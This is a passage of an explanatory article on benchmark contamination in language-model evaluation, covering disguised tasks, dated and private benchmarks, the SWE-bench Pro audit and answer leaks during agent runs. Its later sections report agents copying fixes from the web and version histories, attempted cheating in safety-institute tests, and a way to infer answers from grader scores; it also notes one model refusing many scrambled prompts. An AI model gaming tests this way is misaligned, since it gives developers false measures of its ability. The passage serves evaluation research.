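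Testing a model without the tools and extended reasoning it would use to work out an answer can at least give an upper bound on how much of its score recall could explain. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it with its usual tools. Without tools or extended reasoning, it scored 24.0%. Some of those answers still involved long deductions. Counting only correct answers from short responses lowered the score to 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. The bound is approximate, because a search result might prompt the model to recall an answer that it would not recall from the question alone.

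Anthropic also searched its training data for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the questions with their answers. Yet Mythos Preview scored higher on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals, so exposure probably contributed little to its score. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data but could not easily write equivalent new questions. It therefore could not measure the effect of exposure, and left the benchmark's results out of the system card.

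## Does performance fall when a familiar task is disguised?

Researchers can also look for recall by changing how a task looks while keeping the reasoning it requires. If a model scores lower on the disguised version, part of its original score may have come from recognising the task. The test needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can run it on any model.

Disguising a task usually changes more than its appearance, however. In the earlier median example, a tester could rename the function `kappa` and describe the job without the word "median". A model that had learned the standard solution under its usual name would lose that cue, but even a model that had never seen the task would lose a short, exact description of what to compute. Differences between the two sets of tasks can also distort the result. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark with factual and fictitious versions of its documents,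 builds both from the same templates so that neither version is harder by accident.

### Familiar procedures under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task but kept the general procedure, and called the results counterfactual tasks. Unlike a pure disguise, a change of rules also changes the right answer. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 34 is 62 instead of 61. Another was to work out what a Python program returns if list positions start at one instead of zero.

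GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 98.2% of the additions right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It gave the correct next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it could mostly follow the rule. On the Python task, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

The researchers acknowledge that the versions may differ in difficulty, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. But difficulty does not easily explain why GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six extra digit symbols, and only 56.5% in base 11, which needs one. Base 16 is common in computing, so GPT-4 had probably seen far more of it. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so a low score did not mean that it was unable to do the task.

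### School mathematics with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same rules. Gemma2-9B scored 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. For 21 of 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the range of that model's scores on the new versions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation and argued more broadly that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

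Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. After allowing for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions, they found a statistically significant effect in only eight models. When they also accounted for the larger numbers in the new versions, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

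With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points is hard to detect, so the other models may have been affected even though their results were not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues now note that their results would not be significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

All the models Długosz and colleagues tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none were recent. Results for newer models are mixed. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every model it tested, all recent at the time, scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic confound this comparison too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made graded changes to the same 100 questions and found that stronger models mostly handled new formats and wording well. They did much worse when a question rested on an impossible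 premise, which tests a different skill.

Researchers may also change more than a problem's surface on purpose. MATH-Perturb changes each of its competition problems in two ways. The simple change keeps the method of solution the same, and the hard change requires a different method. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of the problems with simple changes and 84.0% of those with hard changes. Researchers who mixed the two kinds of change could mistake added difficulty for lost recall.

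### Newer models on scrambled text and meaningless names

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of AIME problems without changing the numbers or answers. They used 13 reversible changes, such as spelling each word backwards or alternating the words of two problems, and told the model how to undo each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely kept their scores. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell more, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts, and those refusals are not evidence of recall.

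The open models did much worse, with accuracy falling by up to 54% on average across the changes. Factors other than recall could explain this drop. The open models also got worse at ordinary problems when they had to solve several others first in the same answer, which suggests that long preliminary work harms their reasoning. Golikov and colleagues also counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as a failure, and unscrambling left fewer tokens for the mathematics.

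Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on planning tasks, such as restacking blocks, in which the model must find a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, then replaced every name in them with a random string.

| Model | Tasks solved with normal names | Tasks solved with random strings |
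|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The tasks were new, so the models could not have been recalling particular solutions. The drop must come from losing either the meaning of the names or familiarity with the type of task. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight types from their structure alone. It solved seven fewer tasks in those four types and seven fewer in the other four, so recognising the type did not visibly reduce the drop. Its overall score was nearly unchanged, but it used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks.

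*When Names Disappear* (2025) gives more direct evidence that names can trigger recall. Changing the names in a program lowered nearly every model's accuracy at predicting the program's output by at least ten points. The researchers also gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model still answered with the output for the old input. Such answers became much rarer after renaming and often disappeared. Failing to understand a program without meaningful names would not explain why models had given the old output.

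### The same bugs in a disguised repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues used a system called SchrodingerRepo to disguise whole software projects. Their memory probe had found signs of recall on most SWE-bench Verified tasks but, like OpenAI's, could not show whether scores depended on that recall. SchrodingerRepo tests this by giving agents the same bugs in code that looks different.

The disguise has four levels:

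1. A language model rewords the problem report, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. The system renames the project's folders, files, classes and functions.
3. It reorders the functions and classes within a file, except where one must come before another for the code to work.
4. A model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

At the second level, for example, Django's class `QuerySet`, which represents a collection of records from a database, becomes `LedgerSuite`. The system replaces "Query" with "Ledger" and "Set" with "Suite", and also uses "Ledger" for "Query" in the project's other names. It doesn't change names from Python itself or from outside libraries. The files on disk also keep their real names. A translator substitutes the new names in everything the agent reads, and restores the real names in the agent's commands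 before they run.

The researchers ran the project's tests on each reordered or rewritten version to check that the disguise had neither broken the project nor fixed the bug. They kept a version only if every test that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. An engineer reviewed the reworded reports, and reviewers inspected 100 random tasks at each level. After the agent finished, the system converted its work back into a patch for the original project and graded it with the usual tests.

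The researchers ran the agents on three differently disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. The figures are percentages of tasks solved in one attempt. The agent could take up to 250 actions in that attempt, such as reading files and running code, so it was not one-shot in the sense used here.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
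| Reworded report | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Renamed identifiers | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Reordered code | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

The full disguise lowered these models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. The researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so the larger drop fits a recall explanation. But they did not report its results on the other 200 tasks, which would have shown whether the disguise lowers its score less on tasks with weaker signs of recall.

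Renaming lowered performance the most in all three models tested level by level. Rewording the report barely lowered it, so the agents did not depend much on the exact text of the benchmark's reports. The measured effects of reordering and rewriting may be too small, because the researchers applied them only to files or passages that the gold patch changes.

Renaming also replaces helpful names with misleading ones, since "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting more than a database query. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading names hurt code models more than random strings did. The earlier work used much older and smaller models, but the same effect could explain some of the drop here.

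A similar experiment shows how much added difficulty alone might lower performance. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed SWE-bench Verified projects to make the agent read more code, without changing what the code does. It routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed decoys beside the file with the bug, and moved constants into separate files. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li and colleagues interpret the drop as weakness at connecting information across files, while Chen and colleagues interpret theirs as lost familiarity, but we can't tell which explanation is right from the size of a drop.

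### The same disguise on newer tasks

Chen and colleagues therefore applied the full disguise to tasks that the model could not have seen. They used 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, taken from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. If the disguise itself made tasks harder, it should have lowered the score here too.

| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
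| Solved, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Solved, disguised | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Average actions, original | 11.25 | 15.82 |
| Average actions, disguised | 19.83 | 17.11 |

The effect of familiarity is then the drop on old tasks minus the drop on new ones:

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 percentage points.

The unchanged score also makes it less likely that faults in the translator caused the drop on SWE-bench Verified, since the same translator handled the newer tasks.

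The control is too small to support the full 11.2 points, however. The agent solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%), and the disguise could not lower the score on tasks it failed anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, or about 4 percentage points. If the two scores were independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 10 points either way. Using the same tasks in both conditions narrows that margin, but the researchers do not report how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. The result is therefore compatible with a real loss of several points. The researchers also ran this control with only one of their four models.

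The number of actions is better evidence, because its average includes every task, even those the agent failed. The disguise increased that average by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If the new names only made projects harder to search, the two increases should be closer.

But the two sets also differ in projects and difficulty. Renaming may have a greater effect in a large project like Django, where an agent has more places to look. Chen and colleagues found that costs on the newer tasks rose more in well-known, long-standing projects. They attribute this to familiarity, but such projects may also be larger. New bugs from the same projects as SWE-bench Verified would allow a closer comparison, because the agent would know the project but not the fix. If the drop persisted on those bugs, the cause would be familiarity with the project or the loss of useful names,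 not memory of the fixes.

### Whether longer interaction makes up for lost familiarity

In one Django task, the bug is that the framework replaces a programmer's own `get_FOO_display()` method with a generated one. In the original project, the agent searched for that name pattern in the folder where Django keeps such code and soon found the bug. In the disguised project, the generated methods followed the pattern `render_%s_label`, and the code was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries`. There the agent listed folders, read tests and configuration files, and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It took 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same patch.

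Exploration, meaning moving around the project, searching, reading and running small probes, made up 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's. Chen and colleagues do not give the corresponding shares for ordinary runs, so we can't tell whether the disguise made agents favor exploration or, if they always spend about 80% of their actions on it, do more of everything.

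The extra work seems to have recovered some of the loss, but unevenly. DeepSeek-v4-Flash more than doubled its actions, from 46 to 100 per task, and lost 8% of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini, which started with far fewer actions, lost 24%. On SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 43% more actions and its score fell by about half a point out of 100, while GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more and lost 4.6 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that explore more cope better with unfamiliar code. But exploration did not reliably make up the difference, since Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite increased its actions from 51 to 92 and still lost 25% of its successes on its subset of tasks.

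The limit on actions affects how large the loss appears. The Django run used 217 of its 250 allowed actions, and a slightly harder search would have turned a correct repair into a failure. A tighter limit would make recall look more important, while a looser one might let agents recover by exploring. An experiment would have to vary the disguise and the feedback independently to show how far refinement can replace recall.

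## Does performance hold on tasks that are new or kept private?

Models often score much lower on new or private tasks than on well-known public ones. Recall may explain some of the gap, but the newer tasks are often harder, and some have tests that reject correct work.

Disguising a task leaves the original in the training data. Researchers can instead use tasks that the model could not have trained on, which they can get in three main ways.

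| Source of tasks | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks published after the training cutoff | Training on the task or its published solution | The cutoff may be uncertain, and newer tasks may differ in difficulty or repeat old ones |
| Newly written twins of an old test's questions | Memory of the original answers | The twins may differ in difficulty, and practice on the old test's style helps with both |
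| Tasks that nobody has published | Training on copies from the internet | Outsiders cannot check the tasks, and testing a commercial model sends them to its developer |

Public tests are no longer enough, because some recent models can reproduce many of the questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions and their answers, including 80% of GSM8K's test set and 96% of HumanEval's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 1% and 9%. Counting all such questions as failures lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because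 ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway.

### Newly written twins

The best-known twin benchmark is GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote its 1,205 problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent one that needed a similar number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

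Several checks tested how closely the new problems matched the old ones from GSM8K. When people were shown one new problem among four old ones, they picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

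Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. But even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

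A model may have seen the old test even if its score drops only slightly on a twin, a new test in the same style. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the answers. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. A twin also cannot reveal training on the style it shares with the old test. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, training also raised scores on problems left out of the training data, so a twin might have shown little drop.

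MaxxBench applies a similar idea to agents by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that the models overfit to the original tasks. However, it did not test a model known not to have seen those tasks, as the GSM1k study did, so the changed tasks may simply be harder.

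### How researchers collect dated tasks

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so a tester can score each model only on problems from after its cutoff. Bugs in real projects take more work, because each task needs an environment in which the old code still runs. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated this work in four steps:

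1. They collected about 450,000 code changes linked to problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept those that resolved a single report, changed 1 to 15 files and included tests, which left about 153,400.
2. A language model read each project's documentation and wrote installation instructions. If the installation failed, the model revised them using the error log. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
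3. The system ran the tests before and after the real fix. It kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and left no test broken.
4. Another model rated the clarity of the report, the difficulty of the task and the fairness of the tests. Its ratings agreed with human ones 67% to 81% of the time.

The result was 21,336 tasks, and the researchers chose 294 of them for the first benchmark. Their leaderboard marks any score based partly on problem reports older than the model's release. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks, with more added every month. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the collection to 20 programming languages.

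*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar collection, SWE-bench-Live. An agent sets up each environment, runs the project's tests and tries again if they fail. To keep old code working, it can install only software versions that existed at the code's date. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, based on problems reported between January 2024 and April 2025.

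### Why a lower score on newer tasks can mislead

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the OpenHands harness, solved 43.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% in SWE-bench-Live. Zhang, He and colleagues suggest models may be overfitting to the older benchmark. The gap may also reflect how tasks were selected, since human reviewers chose Verified's tasks for clear reports and fair tests, while SWE-bench-Live relied on automatic checks and drew on many more projects. Some SWE-bench-Live tasks were also more than a year old when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so the model may have seen their fixes too.

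The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues consider contamination a possible cause of the gap, but acknowledge that collecting tasks automatically lets in some that are unclear or unsolvable, which lowers scores.

Scores can also change over time within one benchmark. GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2025 but 26.7% of those from March and April, while none of the other 12 entries fell by more than 1.5 points. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) gives GPT-4.1's stated cutoff as June 2024, before either period. If that date is right, contamination of the January tasks can't explain the drop, which may instead be due to chance or a change in the kinds of task.

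*EvoOtter* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. The system succeeded on 48.1% of tasks from before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release and 54.6% of tasks from after it. The paper takes this as a sign that contamination has little effect, but notes that the newer tasks may be easier, which could hide a benefit from recall on the older ones.

Sorting tasks by difficulty helps only if there are enough tasks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asked agents to rediscover published scientific findings. On easy tasks, o4-mini scored 64.6 for findings from before its cutoff and 42.1 for later ones, but on medium and hard tasks it scored higher for the later findings. GPT-5 also showed no consistent advantage on older findings. The study had only 40 tasks, split by date and difficulty, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

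A task with a recent date may still repeat old content. For example, if a contest set the common exercise of checking whether brackets are correctly paired, the task would count as new by its date, but *TRACER* (2026) shows a reworded version of that exercise in a set of training data.

Training cutoffs are also uncertain. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources that *Beyond Passing Tests* examined. The main training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but the data for later training stages runs to May 2026. A tester who used the earlier date would treat tasks from the eight months in between as new, even though the model may have seen them.

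Few new tasks are available for models with recent cutoffs. Anthropic's current models have a stated cutoff of June 2026, which leaves only a few months of clean tasks. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores consistent with a set of 48 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of them and Opus 4.5 solved 43.8%, although both score about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. Greater recall of the older benchmark could explain why Opus 4.5's score dropped more, but the gap between the two models on the January set is only four or five tasks per run.

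The rules of a live leaderboard may also change. In early 2026, SWE-rebench dropped its limit of 80 steps per task and removed worked examples from the prompt, according to the website AI Productivity. An agent could score differently afterward because it could take more steps to refine its work.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff can mislead even if the tasks are equally hard, because the model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on forecasting questions whose answers became known after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers. A similar decline could occur in programming as software libraries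 change.

A second model can help to separate these effects. Suppose that an older model solves 50% of contest problems from the months before its cutoff and 38% of those from the months after. A newer model, whose cutoff is later than all of these problems, solves 70% and 67%. The estimated effect of exposure is the change in the difference between the two models:

(50 − 70) − (38 − 67) = 9 percentage points.

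The newer model's 3-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the problems became. This estimate is valid even if the newer model has seen all the problems, as long as its exposure to them does not change suddenly at the older model's cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie used this method on LiveCodeBench, with models that had 2025 cutoffs as the comparison and problems from up to 160 days before and after each tested model's cutoff. The estimated effect was 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a statistically significant effect at the other dates they tried. If harder problems had caused these effects, both models should have shown them at the same date, so the timing is good evidence of exposure.

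Comparing programming languages can help separate recall from problem difficulty. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate was lower on problems from after its training cutoff than on older ones. The Java rate fell from 52.0% to 32.8%, and the Scala rate from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, the success rate stayed low and stable. If the newer problems were just harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, although the low scores in OCaml and Haskell left less room for a drop.

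*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measured signs of memorisation instead of accuracy in six models, using benchmarks with a new edition every year. All six showed more signs of memorisation on editions from before their cutoffs than on later ones, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The evidence for newer models is weaker. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found no significant effect at the models' own cutoffs when they compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with other companies' models. They found one for GPT-5.5 when they compared its forecasts with archived ones from earlier GPT-5 models, but that result is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The tests could also have missed small effects.

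Comparing tasks published just before and just after a model's training cutoff may also understate the effect of recall on older benchmarks, because tasks published just before the cutoff have had little time to be copied. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had added test questions to a model's training data. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified have had years to be copied and discussed.

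### SWE-bench Pro's public and private parts

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, combined public and private tasks in one benchmark for the company Scale AI.

| Part | Tasks | Projects | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks, code and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Code only |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startup codebases | Scores only |

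The open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but the licences do not prevent it. A model could also have trained on the fixes in the held-out part, because only the selection of tasks is secret. The commercial part gives the strongest protection because its code was never public.

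SWE-bench Pro was designed to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. Its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. Leading models first scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. This gap is weak evidence of contamination because the extra difficulty could also explain it.

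The public and commercial parts are a closer match because Deng and colleagues built both the same way. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved by models that used the same harness on both parts. The public scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The commercial scores come from a copy of the private leaderboard by Morph, which sells AI coding services.

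| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | −4.8 |

GPT-5.4 lost three times as many points as Opus 4.6 between the public and commercial tasks, a difference that harder commercial tasks would not easily explain. GPT-5.4 may have recalled more of the public projects, or the models may differ in how well they handle the startups' programming languages. Some of the difference may also be chance, because each commercial score has a margin of error of about six points. Agents may also have found some fixes in the public projects' version histories during the run.

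Comparisons are even less reliable when the conditions differ. In an early comparison by Scale Labs, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public part and 14.9% on the commercial part. Its public score on the leaderboard is now 41.8%, achieved at a high reasoning setting and probably with looser limits on cost and the number of turns. Comparing that figure with the old commercial score would widen the gap from 8 points to 27.

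Testing a commercial model can expose private tasks, because the harness has to send each task and any relevant code to the developer's servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k problems this way. They believed that developers do not normally train on such requests, but held back some extra problems in case they were wrong. For programming tasks, the tester can keep the gold patch and hidden tests, so the developer would receive the questions and its model's attempts but not the official answers. The private sets of the ARC puzzle benchmarks face the same risk when organisers test commercial models.

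### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation that July, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. The audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined these tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

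Some tests required details that the task description omitted or contradicted. In one task reported by Morph, from the music server Navidrome, a function must return no transcoding value according to the description, but the test requires one with the ID `"1"`. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks.

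That leaves about 25% of the tasks with faults that tend to get correct work rejected. Yet OpenAI reports that the best score on the public part had reached 80.3%, so the model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks and must have solved at least 5% despite such faults. It may have inferred the missing requirement from nearby code, remembered the real fix, or found it during the run. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too strictly.

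If recall helps models pass faulty tests, these tests raise public scores relative to private ones, even when the models program equally well on both. According to Morph, Scale released a second version of the public part, with 642 validated tasks, in September 2026. OpenAI's audit did not cover the commercial part, and outsiders cannot check that part because its code and tests are private.

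## Can the loop itself give the agent the answer?

An agent can find the answer during the run, on the web, in the project's version history or in the grader's replies, rather than remembering it or working it out. In recent tests on public programming benchmarks, blocking access to the web and the version history lowered some agents' scores by 14 to 21 percentage points. Each extra round gives an agent another chance to find a leaked answer, so when a long loop scores higher than a single attempt, some of the gain may come from looking up the fix rather than from refinement.

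### Answers on the web and in version histories

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's web search returns the benchmark's own questions or answers. Scale AI reported it in 2025 after finding that agents had looked up answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%. That figure probably covers only the questions whose answers the agents had looked up.

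*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a web-searching agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. For 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages containing the answer. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after. Part of that increase comes from counting "no answer yet" as wrong.

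The effect on whole benchmarks was smaller, which the paper reports as up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. But the agent found the answer to only three of those questions, which could raise its score by at most two percentage points. In a separate trial, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it hardly needed the leaked answers.

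Programming tasks have a second source of leaks. A copy of a project normally includes its full version history, which records every change to the code. Benchmark builders reset the code to the version before the fix, but later versions may remain in the copy. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents reading these later versions. When CAISI searched its own logs, it found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes on some tasks, though never the fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 had solved two of 498 tasks after reading newer code it downloaded from the web.

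Such cases have since become common on some benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the company behind the coding tool Cursor. A model reviewed the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and flagged 57% of them as cases where the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, the agent had taken the fix from the version history, which was possible because Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction by SWE-bench's maintainers.

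Cursor then removed the history and blocked all network access except package downloads. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *MemDev-Bench*, using 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, and told the agent not to look for solutions. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the last row comes from *MemDev-Bench*.

| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
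|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (part) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3 | 73.2 |

Restrictions also cut agents off from documentation, which could lower scores even if the agents weren't looking up answers. But Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under Cursor's restrictions, so losing documentation probably had little effect there. *MemDev-Bench* offers no such check. With restrictions, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the newer model's apparent improvement depended on open access.

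Agents often copy fixes they could have written themselves. According to Jain, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Those successes accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the restrictions lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks unaided. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the report on the benchmark's revised version. A leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked. It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance, since agents do not solve the same tasks on every run.

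Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models exploit leaks far more often, though the GPT models' scores generally fell less than those of the newest Claude models. Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. Its figures don't measure how much the attempts raised scores.

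Run length also seems to matter. Cursor saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when the agent was prompted to keep working without stopping. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 9 points at its highest reasoning setting and by 4 to 5 points at its three lowest. A loop that runs longer than its baseline may therefore benefit more from leaks, even if both have the same access.

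### Answers in the grader's replies

The harness can also reveal the answer in its feedback. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, describes 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model. Most of these leaks came through feedback text, tool results with hidden details attached, or error messages meant to help the agent retry. Training in such environments could teach a model to look for leaks.

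An agent that can submit repeatedly can learn about the answer from its score alone. Suppose the answer to a task is a list of ten yes-or-no values, and the grader reports only how many are right. A random guess gets all ten right about once in a thousand tries. An agent that changes one value at a time and watches the score needs at most 11 submissions, and can succeed without understanding the problem.

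### Fitting the work to visible tests

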